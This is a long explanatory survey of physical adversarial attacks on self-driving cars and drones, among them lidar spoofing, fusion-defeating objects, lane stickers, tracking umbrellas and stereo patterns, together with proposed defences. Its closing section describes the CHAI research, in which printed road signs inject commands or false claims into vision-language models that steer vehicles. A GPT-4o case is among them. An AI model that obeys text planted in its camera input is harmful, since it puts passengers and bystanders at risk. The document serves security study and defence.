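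Better models can therefore fix only part of the problem. Cao, Zhou and colleagues suggested filtering out ground reflections and retraining on adversarial examples, which might well stop attacks that use a few dozen points. Neither defense can recover a pedestrian whose points are gone. But the model affects how many points the attacker has to remove. In recorded data, Apollo stopped detecting pedestrians when the 2022 removal attack covered 3°, although removing all their points took 8°. The Horizon's detector kept detecting the pedestrian until about 95% of the pedestrian's points had disappeared.

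### Shadows, occlusion and other physical checks

A solid object blocks the laser, so a lidar shouldn't record points behind it. The 2020 paper on sparse false cars uses this occlusion in a defence called CARLO, which works with existing detectors. If a supposed car has only a few dozen points and the lidar still measures the road through it, the car is probably false. The check should work less well against thousands of false points, because each one normally replaces the genuine point behind it, so a dense false car would block the background much as a real one does.

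CARLO also failed against the 2022 removal attack, which leaves no false object to inspect. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed two other checks. The first looks for a shadow, an area without points, that has no object in front of it. It detected 91.2% of attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of normal cases. If that rate applied to every scan, a lidar that scans ten times a second would produce nearly two false alarms a second. The second check examines the horizontal directions of the points. It detected every attack and raised false alarms in only 0.02% of normal cases, or about one every eight minutes on the same assumption. It presumably works much better because the attack leaves a whole wedge of the scan empty.

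High-frequency removal fills the wedge with random points instead, so these results may not apply to it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect software to recognise such a random pattern easily, but they did not test this. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still ranks this attack among the most effective and notes that the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Both can be true because a scan as a whole may look random even if no single point looks wrong. A car could then detect the attack but be unable to recover the pedestrian's position from the point cloud. The 2026 paper therefore proposes to reconstruct the scene with a neural network from the full waveform of the received light, most of which a lidar normally discards when it calculates a distance. A simpler response is to slow down when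 the scan makes no sense. A camera may also still detect the pedestrian, unless the attacker has fooled it as well.

Laser spoofing can also cause errors in a vehicle's estimate of its position. Many robots match each lidar scan to earlier scans or a map to estimate how far they have moved, and false points can shift the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated this on a real robot travelling a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work in cities and indoors, where the many walls and corners had often made earlier attacks fail. Both attacks are level 2.

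Nagata and colleagues' defence compares the movement calculated from the lidar scans with the movement measured by the inertial unit, which the laser doesn't affect. They report that this detected the attacks accurately and reduced the error in position. It is a good check for localisation, but an inertial unit can't detect a pedestrian on the road.

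## Attacks on cameras and lidar together

If a laser removes a pedestrian's lidar points, a camera can still record the pedestrian, and lidar can still measure a car whose printed camouflage fools a camera. Researchers have therefore often recommended sensor fusion as a general defence against attacks on a single sensor. As Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, this advice assumes that the attacker leaves at least one sensor alone, so that some fusion method could rely on that sensor to correct the rest.

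A car with only a camera and a lidar can detect a disagreement between them, but it can't use a majority vote to determine which is correct. If one attack deceives both sensors, there is no disagreement to detect.

### When the sensors disagree

Suppose lidar detects an obstacle 15 metres ahead while the camera detects only empty road. Someone may be aiming a laser at the lidar, or the camera may have missed a real person in dark clothes. The car's response depends on the stage of processing at which it combines data from the two sensors.

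In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their finished detections. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, describe a common way to match them. The software projects the lidar's box into the camera image and accepts a match if

IoU = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box) > τ,

where τ is a threshold the designer chooses. In the example there is no camera box to match, so another rule has to decide. If the car brakes for anything that either sensor detects, false lidar points can stop it, but an attacker who wants to hide a real pedestrian has to deceive both sensors. If it brakes only when both agree, false lidar points achieve nothing by themselves, but hiding the pedestrian from one sensor is enough.

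Early fusion combines the data before detection, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the image so that a neural network receives colour and distance together. In the example, the network would receive points at 15 metres on pixels that look like asphalt. It has no separate detections to compare and produces a single confidence score, so the outcome depends on its training. Early fusion can detect relationships between the sensors' data that late fusion misses, but it needs more computing power and precise calibration. Late fusion is easier to inspect and lets engineers add hand-written safety rules. Apollo and Autoware.AI, whose detectors Cao and colleagues attacked, both use late fusion.

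### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

A sticker on an object barely affects its lidar points. Cao and colleagues therefore changed an object's shape, which alters both the pixels in the image and the positions of the points. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of its surface mesh by up to 2 cm in each direction. The search minimised the average, over random positions and rotations t, of

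C₁(t(S′)) + C₂(t(S′)) + λ × R(S′),

where S′ is the altered shape, C₁ and C₂ are the camera and lidar detectors' confidence that an object is there, and R penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look odd. The number λ weights this penalty. If neither detector reports the cone, no late-fusion rule can bring it back.

A lidar point is either inside one of Apollo's grid cells or outside it, so moving the point slightly usually changes nothing, and the search has no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced this hard boundary with a steep but smooth curve. In their example, ordinary interpolation assigns a point to its correct cell with a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, while the steeper curve gives a weight of almost 1. The full method hid the cone in 100% of test scenes, compared with 9% for a search without gradients and 8% for random dents of similar size.

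The team tested the method in four ways, and only the test with a scale model used both kinds of sensor on a physical object:

| Test | Sensors | Normal object detected | Altered object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added to recorded road scenes, 7 m ahead | Both, digitally | 100% of scenes | 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size 75 cm cube on a real road | Lidar only | 84 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
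| Cone at 1:6.67 scale in a laboratory | Both, physically | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving at 30 km/h in a simulator | Both, simulated | 100 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs |

In the simulator, Apollo always stopped for the normal cone and always hit the altered one. According to the log, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the fusion stage had no detection of it to use.

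The laboratory test is weaker evidence than its 90% success rate suggests. The sensors were about 45 cm from the model, which corresponds to 3 metres on a real road. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop within 3 metres only if its speed is at most about 23 km/h, so a faster car would have to detect the cone much earlier. All 20 positions lay within an area equivalent to 40 by 40 cm, which the team chose because the detectors found the normal cone most reliably there. Digital tests covered distances from 5 to 35 metres, with success rates above 95%, but nobody tested those distances with a printed cone and both sensors. The attack is at level 2 for evading the detectors and level 1 for causing a crash.

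The attack also requires knowledge of the detectors' internals. Toy cars designed for one pair of detectors evaded other pairs in about 75% of cases, but the pairs came from only two lidar and two camera models, so some had a model in common. The team did not test early fusion or radar. A person on the road might still not notice anything wrong. In a survey, 105 people generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original, and real traffic cones are often battered.

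Defending the individual detectors helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without affecting the detection of normal cones. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could include it in the search, so it probably protects less than this result suggests. For an altered bench, retraining the camera detector on adversarial examples reduced the success rate to 69%.

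### False points in line with a real car

To shape an adversarial object, an attacker needs a model to optimise it against. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues studied whether an attacker without such a model could deceive fusion by attacking only the lidar.

The first experiment used the older method of injecting up to 200 false points in the pattern of a partly hidden car, ignoring what the camera records. Detectors that use only lidar often reported a car. Of four detectors that combine camera and lidar, three reported one in fewer than 5% of cases. The fourth remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. This is the best experimental support for fusion as a defence, but it applies only to attackers who ignore the camera.

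The new attack exploits the lack of a direct distance measurement in an ordinary camera image. A box around a car in the image could belong to a small car nearby or a larger one further away. The box extends into space as a pyramid with its tip at the camera, called a frustum once the tip is cut off. False lidar points placed anywhere in this frustum line up with the real car in the image. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 lidar points. Twenty false points about 7 metres behind it were enough to make a fusion detector report the car there and miss it at its real position.

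Such an error can pass the matching test used in late fusion. A car at 32 metres looks 25/32 as wide and as high as it does at 25 metres, so its box has (25/32)² ≈ 0.61 of the area. If the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the IoU is 0.61, which is above a matching threshold of 0.5. With that threshold, an attacker could move the reported car to any distance between about 18 and 35 metres. Moving it closer may make the victim's car brake hard, and moving it farther away may make the victim's car brake too late.

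Hallyburton and colleagues used recorded road scenes to simulate over 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which combined camera and lidar data. They varied the number of false lidar points from 2 to 200 and their position from 10 metres in front of the target car to 30 metres behind it. For targets between 15 and 60 metres away, the attacks could create a false car near almost every real one, though they failed more often against one fusion detector beyond 40 metres. At 35 metres, they could also make six of the seven detectors miss about half of the real cars.

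These figures describe the best case for the attacker, because a target counts as vulnerable if any combination of number and position works. Suppose there were 300 combinations for each target and each had an independent 1% chance of success. The share of vulnerable targets would then be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

although a single attempt would nearly always fail. The real attack is probably much more reliable than this, since results with 60 points were already close to the overall rate and a random cluster worked about as well as the outline of a car. But an attacker on the road still has to choose a distance without knowing which ones will work.

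For the physical test, the team placed a laser behind a parked car and aimed it over the roof at a stationary VLP-16 lidar, whose timing is predictable. They could move a cluster of false points steadily towards or away from the car, which is level 2 evidence that an attacker can place the points. The effects on the fusion detectors were measured on recorded data, and those on Apollo's tracking and driving decisions were measured in a simulator, so the evidence for both is level 1. Newer lidars randomise their timing, which would presumably scatter the cluster along the line of sight and make this attack much harder.

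An attacker in the same lane is usually in line with the car ahead, so the frustum is easy to reach. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the same group, lists three defences that failed to detect the attack. One of them, CARLO, rejects a detected car if lidar measures the road through it. CARLO also created a new weakness, because an attacker could make it reject a real car by placing random points behind that car. With up to 200 points, this worked in more than 40% of simulated cases at 50 metres.

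The most direct remedy is to give the camera a way to measure distance. Estimates accurate to within 10% would reveal a mismatch if a car that looks 25 metres away to the camera appeared at 32 metres in the lidar data. Duke University's announcement of the research, *WARNING* (2022), suggests 3D cameras or data from nearby cars. *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (2023) proposes measuring how well the sensors agree, and a form of fusion that tracks objects separately from lidar and from distances estimated in single camera images. These estimates come from another learned component, which attackers can also target. Two cameras set apart would measure distance geometrically instead, but they can also fail in darkness or glare.

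### How often researchers have tested fusion

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, published from 2019 to 2025. The attack altered the input to the sensors in 41 studies, targeted the processing in seven, and targeted the fusion stage in six. These numbers add up to 54 because some attacks belong to more than one group. The altered cone, for example, changes what the sensors measure in order to defeat the fused system. Most of the studies evaluated their attacks on datasets or in simulation, and fewer tested them physically.

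Sixteen of the 48 papers propose defences that involve several sensors. Khan and colleagues object that such papers often include no experiment showing that fusion would stop even the attack they describe, let alone one designed to deceive several sensors. The objection is fair, and Hallyburton and colleagues' results show why it matters. Three of their fusion detectors resisted carelessly placed false points very well, so a researcher who tested only those points would have reported a successful defence.

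The survey also presents a new attack that combines an infrared laser with lidar spoofing to create a fake obstacle for both sensors. Khan and colleagues tested it only in a digital simulation (level 1), so their conclusion that the threat is practical is too strong. An attacker would have to keep two signals aligned on two sensors of a moving car, and the simulation can't show whether anyone could do that on a road.

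### Tape over a lens

At the VehicleSec symposium in August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich presented an attack in which a film over a camera or lidar bends light by a fixed angle, so the sensor receives a real scene from the wrong direction. The attack does not change the surroundings or inject a signal. Their paper, *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, is summarised in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026).

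A shift of 20° seriously disturbed lane detection from camera images and estimates of the car's own movement from lidar scans. It barely changed the confidence of object detectors, because a shifted pedestrian still looks like a pedestrian, but it made the detected positions wrong. If a sensor's view turns by 20°, an object 20 metres straight ahead appears 20 × sin 20° ≈ 6.8 metres to one side, nearly two lanes away. The researchers warn that the car might drive into the opposite lane. They tested the film in a simulation, in a laboratory and on a research vehicle, so the attack is at level 2.

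Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that the attacker must touch the car but can reach both kinds of sensor from outside. Someone could therefore apply the film to a parked car and leave, whereas a laser attack has to continue while the victim drives. A car could also check for the film before setting off. Calipari and colleagues propose detecting it from physical traces in the sensor data and from contradictions in the scene.

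Fusion should help if the film covers only one sensor, because the camera and lidar would then place every object in different directions. With matching films on both, they could show objects in the same wrong direction. The wheels and the inertial unit would still measure the car's actual movement, so comparing the camera and lidar data with those measurements should reveal a problem. These expectations follow from the geometry, and the paper's summary doesn't report a test of either case.

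Mirrors can also mislead a sensor with genuine light. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, presented at the same symposium, Yahia, Alla and colleagues used flat mirrors to create false obstacles in lidar data and hide real ones. In tests on an autonomous vehicle running Autoware, the false obstacles triggered emergency braking. Adding a camera might not resolve the error, because a camera pointed at the mirror would also record a reflected scene, but the paper's summary covers only lidar.

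### How much fusion raises the attacker's cost

Fusion offers the most protection when an attacker uses separate attacks on the camera and the lidar. If each attack works half the time and their failures are independent, both work in only a quarter of attempts. The attacker also has to bring two sets of equipment and use them at the same moment.

The cone and the frustum attack do not need separate equipment for each sensor. An attacker using the cone needs no electronics on the road, but must first obtain the detectors or closely related ones, run a long computation and print the object, which at full size requires an industrial printer. The frustum attack needs the same laser equipment as ordinary lidar spoofing and no knowledge of the detectors, but it also needs a real car in the right place and a clear line of sight to the victim's lidar. An attacker therefore needs better planning to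 defeat fusion, but not necessarily twice the equipment. Fusion protects well against an attacker who considers only one sensor, but much less well against one who has studied how the car combines them.

This estimate is based on research systems. None of these experiments attacked a commercial car, and robotaxi makers may use checks they haven't published. Many cars also have radar, which the cone and frustum experiments didn't include. Cao and colleagues expect radar to make an attack harder but not impossible, because an object's shape affects radar echoes too. Khan and colleagues' survey includes one study in which specially made objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

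## Perception errors that steer cars and drones

Besides detecting objects, perception software supplies measurements that a controller uses continuously, such as a car's position in its lane or a drone's distance from the person it follows. An error in one of these measurements directly changes how the vehicle moves.

A perception error can move a vehicle off course because the feedback controller keeps acting until the measured value matches the target. Suppose a car should stay in the centre of its lane and x is its true distance from the centre. If the perception software reports x + b, where b is a constant error, the controller steers until x + b = 0, so the car settles at x = −b. With an error of half a metre, the car drives half a metre off centre while the software reports that it is centred. A more precise controller would only follow the false measurement more closely.

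### Three stickers on a test track

Many ordinary cars have lane centring. A learned lane detector finds the lane lines in a camera image, a controller plans a path midway between them, and the car steers along it. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on lane recognition in a Tesla Model S. The team had already gained full control of the Autopilot computer, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, so it could study the software from the inside. It first tried to stop the car from recognising a real lane by blurring the markings. IFLScience reports that the car still recognised the lane, and that the team thought disabling lane recognition with unobtrusive markings would be difficult.

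As with traffic signs, adding something false was easier than hiding something real. The team used three stickers to mark a false lane on the road, and the car followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic. This took place on a test track, according to CDRinfo's *Hackers Use Little Stickers To Trick Tesla Autopilot Into The Wrong Lane*. The attack is at level 3 because a physical change to the road misdirected a commercial car.

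Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual", the South China Morning Post reported. Tesla accepted that the stickers worked and relied on the driver to prevent harm, which is reasonable only if the driver has enough time to react.

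### A dirty patch and 0.9 seconds

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) measured that time for an attack on OpenPilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners can install in ordinary cars. The attacker lays down a printed patch that looks like a dirt-covered road repair. The patch uses only shades of grey, stays darker than the lane lines and leaves them in place, so a person still sees the lane correctly.

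An attack succeeds if the car leaves its lane before the driver can react. A car in the middle of its lane has to move 0.735 metres sideways to cross the line on a standard American highway, or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. Sato and colleagues used an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

Fooling the lane detector in a single camera frame achieves almost nothing. OpenPilot limits the steering wheel to 0.25° of movement every 10 milliseconds, so it can turn by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. But if the error persists, the steering angle grows, the growing angle turns the car faster and faster, and the sideways distance increases with roughly the cube of the time:

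y ≈ v²kt³/(6L),

where v is the speed, k is the rate at which the front wheels turn and L is the distance between the axles. For a car with L = 2.7 metres whose front wheels turn one degree for every 16 degrees at the steering wheel, the limit gives k ≈ 0.027 radians per second. At 45 mph the car is then about 9 cm off course after half a second and 68 cm off after a full second. This rough calculation ignores tyre slip, but it shows why the patch has to keep working from frame to frame.

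Each steering movement changes what the camera records next, so Sato and colleagues computed how the car would move after each frame, warped the recorded road image to match the new position, and ran the lane detector again. The controller's calculations have no usable gradient for optimising the steering angle directly, so they adjusted the patch to bend the detected lane lines as far as possible to one side. They also tested a patch optimised by averaging over random viewing positions, without accounting for the car's own movement. With a patch area 36 metres long, it succeeded in 50% of scenarios, compared with 100% for the full method. At 12 metres, the rates were 0% and 66%.

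In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds on average, so even a driver who reacts within a second would be late. The car's movement was calculated only from simple vehicle data such as the steering ratio and the distance between the axles. This presumably leaves out tyre slip, so a real car at motorway speed might take somewhat longer to leave the lane. A driver who noticed the patch could also take over, but in a survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would do so 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a clean patch.

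The recorded drives contained digital patches. Three further tests each covered a different part of the chain:

| Test | What was real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printed road and patch at 1:12 scale | Print, light and OpenPilot's own camera | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
| Driving simulator | OpenPilot's software | Collision with a barrier or truck from all 18 starting positions |
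| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | Car, controller and brakes | Collision with cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 0 of 10 without the attack |

In the Camry, the researchers fed the false lane lines directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road, because they had no private test track and OpenPilot would not engage below 28 mph. The scale model used a commercial camera unit, but on a tripod above a paper road. Nobody has therefore shown a full-size patch making a real car leave its lane. The attack is at level 2.

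None of the Camry's safety features prevented a collision. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same lane detector. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. At 28 mph the car covers under 6 metres in that time, but it needs about 11 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 m/s². Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attribute this to a cautious setting that avoids false alarms. Cardboard may also be harder for the car's sensors to detect than another vehicle.

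Comma.ai, which makes OpenPilot, takes much the same position as Tesla. Its *What is openpilot?* requires drivers to watch the road and be able to take control immediately, and the software monitors their attention. This general policy doesn't address the attack, which succeeds before an attentive driver can respond.

The attacker needs the lane detector's weights and recordings of the target road. A patch designed for one version of OpenPilot's detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average, and Sato and colleagues did not test it on other makers' cars. Two people could lay the patch in eight pieces, taking 5 to 10 seconds per piece, and the attack still succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios.

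Sato and colleagues also compared their patch with a painted white line, a stronger version of Keen's stickers. On roads that already had lane lines, a line within a 12-metre area succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios. Keen's stickers had covered less than 5 metres, but they lay on a stretch with no other markings for the detector to follow. The comparison used OpenPilot, so a Tesla might respond differently.

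The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time against five simple image filters, including blurring and JPEG compression, at settings that didn't disrupt normal driving. A detailed map could help, as with traffic signs, but small errors in the car's estimated position would cause false alarms. Keen had proposed a related check, in which the car ignores any lane that leads into oncoming traffic. Both defenses need information about the road that doesn't come from the lane detector.

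### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Some drones can automatically follow a person for filming, police surveillance or stalking. In *FlyTrap*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a patterned umbrella to pull such drones towards the person they were following. The umbrella could help a criminal escape the police or help someone catch a stalker's drone.

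The drone's tracker, a neural network, draws a box around the person in each image. A typical drone of this kind doesn't measure the distance directly. It remembers the size of the box at the start, flies forward when the box shrinks and backs away when it grows. An object of true size s at distance d has an apparent size of

p = fs/d,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At the starting distance d₀, the remembered size is fs/d₀. If the tracker later reports only a fraction r of the true apparent size, the drone moves until

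r × fs/d = fs/d₀, which gives d = r × d₀.

If a drone starts 10 metres from a person and its tracker reports half the person's apparent size, the drone comes to rest 5 metres away. At that distance the person looks twice as large as before, so the tracker reports the original size and the controller stops moving the drone closer.

Xie and colleagues derive the rule with size meaning length, but their digital tests measure how much the box's area shrinks. They wrongly treat half the area as half the distance. A box with half the area has 71% of the length, so the drone would stop at 7.1 metres. It would stop at 5 metres only if the box had a quarter of the area.

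A constant error can't make the drone crash, because the drone stops as soon as the measured size matches the size it is trying to maintain. For the drone to move from 10 metres away to half a metre, the measured size must fall to 5% of the true size. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern over a series of simulated distances. As the drone approaches, the camera picks up finer detail, and the tracker settles on a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella.

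The first test used a research drone and known trackers. Someone carried the drone forward by hand until the box had regained its original size. The drone came within half a metre every time with the progressive patterns, on both trackers tested, but never with patterns optimised for a single distance. The paper also reports 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun. That result is much less informative than the half-metre one because the seven starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began within net-gun range.

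The team then flew three commercial drones, whose software it could not inspect, ten times each. The second threshold, 6 metres, represents the range of an attack that *DoubleStar* introduced in 2022, which uses projected light against the drone's stereo cameras. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Drone | Start | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m | Measured size needed for 0.5 m |
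|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4% of true size |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 | 25% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 | 25% |

These results are at level 3. The DJI Mini 4 Pro's remote control showed the box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew towards the attacker at 5 metres per second. This is good evidence that the false size caused the movement. The team also caught that drone with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. With ten flights per drone, the success rates are imprecise, since six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

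Xie and colleagues suspect that the two small drones crashed because they lack checks that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has. The starting distances could also explain the crashes, since a drone that starts at 2 metres needs a much smaller error to crash. Both explanations may be true, and only a test from equal distances could tell them apart.

The only umbrella that worked on the commercial drones did not use the progressive design. Its pattern looks like a small standing person, and the drones may simply have followed that figure. In digital tests in familiar surroundings, a photograph of the target printed on the umbrella did about as well as this pattern (46.3% compared with 42.0%) against the tracker for which the team had designed the pattern. Photographs did much worse with new people and places. The progressive patterns therefore work well against a known tracker but have not been shown to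 work against commercial ones.

Software that checks whether the tracked box behaves like a pedestrian flagged 60.7% of ordinary attacks but only 2.8% of those designed to evade it. Another defence, which compared the box with a separate person detector and an estimate of the body's pose, flagged 52.4% of the adapted attacks. It also flagged 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, which would make it useless in the rain. Measuring distance directly would address the cause, because the drone could stop moving closer however small the box became. Xie and colleagues did not test this. They told the manufacturers about the attack before publication.

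### Stripes that change the distance

A stereo camera can measure distance directly. It consists of two cameras side by side, and an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in their images. The difference, called disparity, is larger for nearby objects. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows with similar triangles, distance is inversely proportional to disparity:

z = fB/δ,

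where B is the spacing of the cameras and δ is the disparity in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. Accuracy falls with the square of the distance, so an error of one pixel changes the result by about 0.3 metres at 10 metres and by about 3 metres at 30.

The software finds the disparity by matching a small area in the left image to the most similar area in the right one. Stripes make this ambiguous because each one looks like its neighbours. If they repeat every 10 cm on a surface 10 metres away, they repeat every 10 pixels in this camera's images. The correct match gives a disparity of 30 pixels, but 20 and 40 pixels fit equally well, which correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres. The error comes from the matching and affects hand-written algorithms as well as learned ones.

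*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 22 September 2026) describes a study of this weakness. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, with partners at two Japanese universities, tested several sensors, algorithms and learned models and found the same flaw in all of them. In one demonstration, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

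The team is due to present the study in November at the ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security. The announcement gives no success rates, distances or product names, and it doesn't make clear whether a real car braked or its software only calculated that it should. This matters because many braking systems respond to the time left before a collision, which depends on closing speed as well as distance. A constant error in the measured distance to a car travelling at the same speed would leave the closing speed at zero. But the team tested its work on a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site, so level 2 is a reasonable provisional rating.

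The earlier *DepthVanish* (Xing et al., 2025) supports the basic finding but suggests that the pattern needs careful design. Just repeating a texture within a small patch barely worked. One such patch, 7 metres away, produced an estimate of 7.1 metres. The patch probably failed because stereo software also uses the surroundings of an ambiguous area to choose among possible matches, and a small patch leaves plenty of clear surroundings. Regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patch much more effective. It fooled two learned stereo models and an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. This is level 2 because the camera is a component and no robot or car acted on the error.

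In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of small patches by covering a whole vehicle with a texture that blends it into the background. Misjudging the distance to a real vehicle is probably more dangerous than seeing a false obstacle, because the car behind may brake too late. The paper reports wrong depth estimates from stereo models, but the effect on driving remains unknown.

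Rampazzi's team also developed defences. For conventional algorithms, it added a step that detects repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. It also changed how the learned models respond to such patterns, which it considers better than training them on more examples. That approach fits the cause well, because the stripes allow several answers and more training data can't remove the ambiguity. The car still needs another way to measure distance when the software detects that the match is ambiguous.

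### When the rest of the car overrules the model

The Camry and the small drones acted on the false measurements, but other systems may not. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three driving agents in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. An agent here is all the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, came from a public competition and ran with their code unchanged in the main tests. All three used camera images without lidar. The attacker knew the weights of the learned model but nothing about the rest of the agent.

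One set of patches, meant to stop the car, worked on all three agents, and the car failed to complete its route. A patch of random noise had no effect on the TCP agent, and neither did a patch optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting and image quality.

A second set of patches was meant to steer the car into the opposite lane on a straight road or make it miss a right turn. At first, all of them failed. They changed the models' outputs as intended, but not the cars' steering.

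TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, a short series of positions that the car should pass through. Two further modules process the waypoints before the car steers. One is a rule based on satellite positioning. If the direction of the waypoints differs too much from the direction of the next point on the planned route, the agent ignores the waypoints and steers towards the route point. The other is a PID controller, a standard formula that calculates a command from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

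Wong and colleagues switched off parts of the agents to find out which module had counteracted the attack. TCP left its lane without its rules, so the rules had protected it. NEAT still made the right turn without its rules, probably because its PID controller corrected the error. When the researchers replaced NEAT's predicted direction with a constant wrong one, the controller didn't correct this stronger error, and only the rules kept the car in its lane.

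The stopping patches probably succeeded because the rules check only direction. A car has many legitimate reasons to stop, and stopping doesn't contradict the planned route. To catch a false stop, an agent would need separate evidence that the road ahead is clear, for example from lidar.

The same reasoning explains why the Camry's safeguards did not stop the attack. OpenPilot's steering limit slowed the attack but lacked the information to recognise it, and the lane departure warning relied on the same deceived detector. A later module can reject a false measurement if it has independent information about the same quantity and acts on it in time. The Camry's emergency braking did not act in time. Memory can also help, as it did in cars that remembered a traffic sign after detecting it correctly once.

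The CARLA results are at level 1 and narrow. They cover two places in one simulated town, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attack easier. The detailed steering results also leave out Rails, which outputs steering and braking commands directly, with no route points that could override them. Robots whose learned models output movements directly raise the same problem.

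The route rule would also be hard to apply to lane centring. Ordinary satellite positioning is often wrong by several metres, so it can reveal a turn in the wrong direction but not a drift of 0.735 metres. Wong and colleagues calculated that, even in the simulator, the rule made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations, which leaves up to 70% where an attacker who knows the rule might still succeed.

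## Printed signs that vision-language models obey

Engineers cannot collect training data for everything a car or drone may encounter. For example, a drone with a failing motor has to land on whichever roof is nearby, even though its training data won't include that roof with those people on it. Some researchers therefore leave such decisions to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model has learned from a huge range of material, so it can often give a sensible answer about an unfamiliar scene. It can also read text in the images, which gives an attacker a way to influence its answer.

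In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs to change the decisions of vision-language models in drone software, driving software and a small robotic car. The title is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine.

### From the sign to the decision

The first target was a system for emergency landings, which sends the model a photograph from the drone and asks which of two roofs is safer. DriveLM, a research system for driving, supplies six camera images and asks a series of questions, such as which objects matter and which actions could cause a collision, before it asks for an action. CloudTrack searches for an object that matches a description. In a search for a police car, for example, an ordinary detector finds all the cars, and the model then checks which one matches.

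In all three, a vision encoder converts the image I into numbers in the same format as those that represent the words of the developer's prompt p. A language model then computes the answer y from both:

y = f_language(f_vision(I), f_text(p)).

The language model therefore receives the words on a sign together with the developer's question, and it may follow those words as instructions, as Gemini did with the title of a calendar invitation.

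Researchers had already found that written words can influence a model more than the rest of a picture does. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes early experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. When someone stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever the label named. The paper also cites a test of 99 vision-language models, in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

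A sign can also change a model's decision even when the model identifies everything else correctly. In one of Burbano and colleagues' tests, another vehicle blocked the robotic car's path and carried a sign telling the car to go on. OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle and the risk of a collision in its answer, but then interpreted the sign to mean that moving forward was safe.

"Obey" describes only some of these attacks. The signs used against DriveLM and the robotic car contain commands, but the landing sign contains a false statement that a roof is safe, and the CloudTrack sign labels a civilian car as a police car. False information like this could still mislead a model that didn't follow any printed commands.

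### The search for words and colours

This is a black-box attack, but it assumes more than that term suggests, because the attacker can query the target model and knows the task and the developer's prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. The attacker only has to place a sign where the vehicle's camera will record it, without touching the vehicle.

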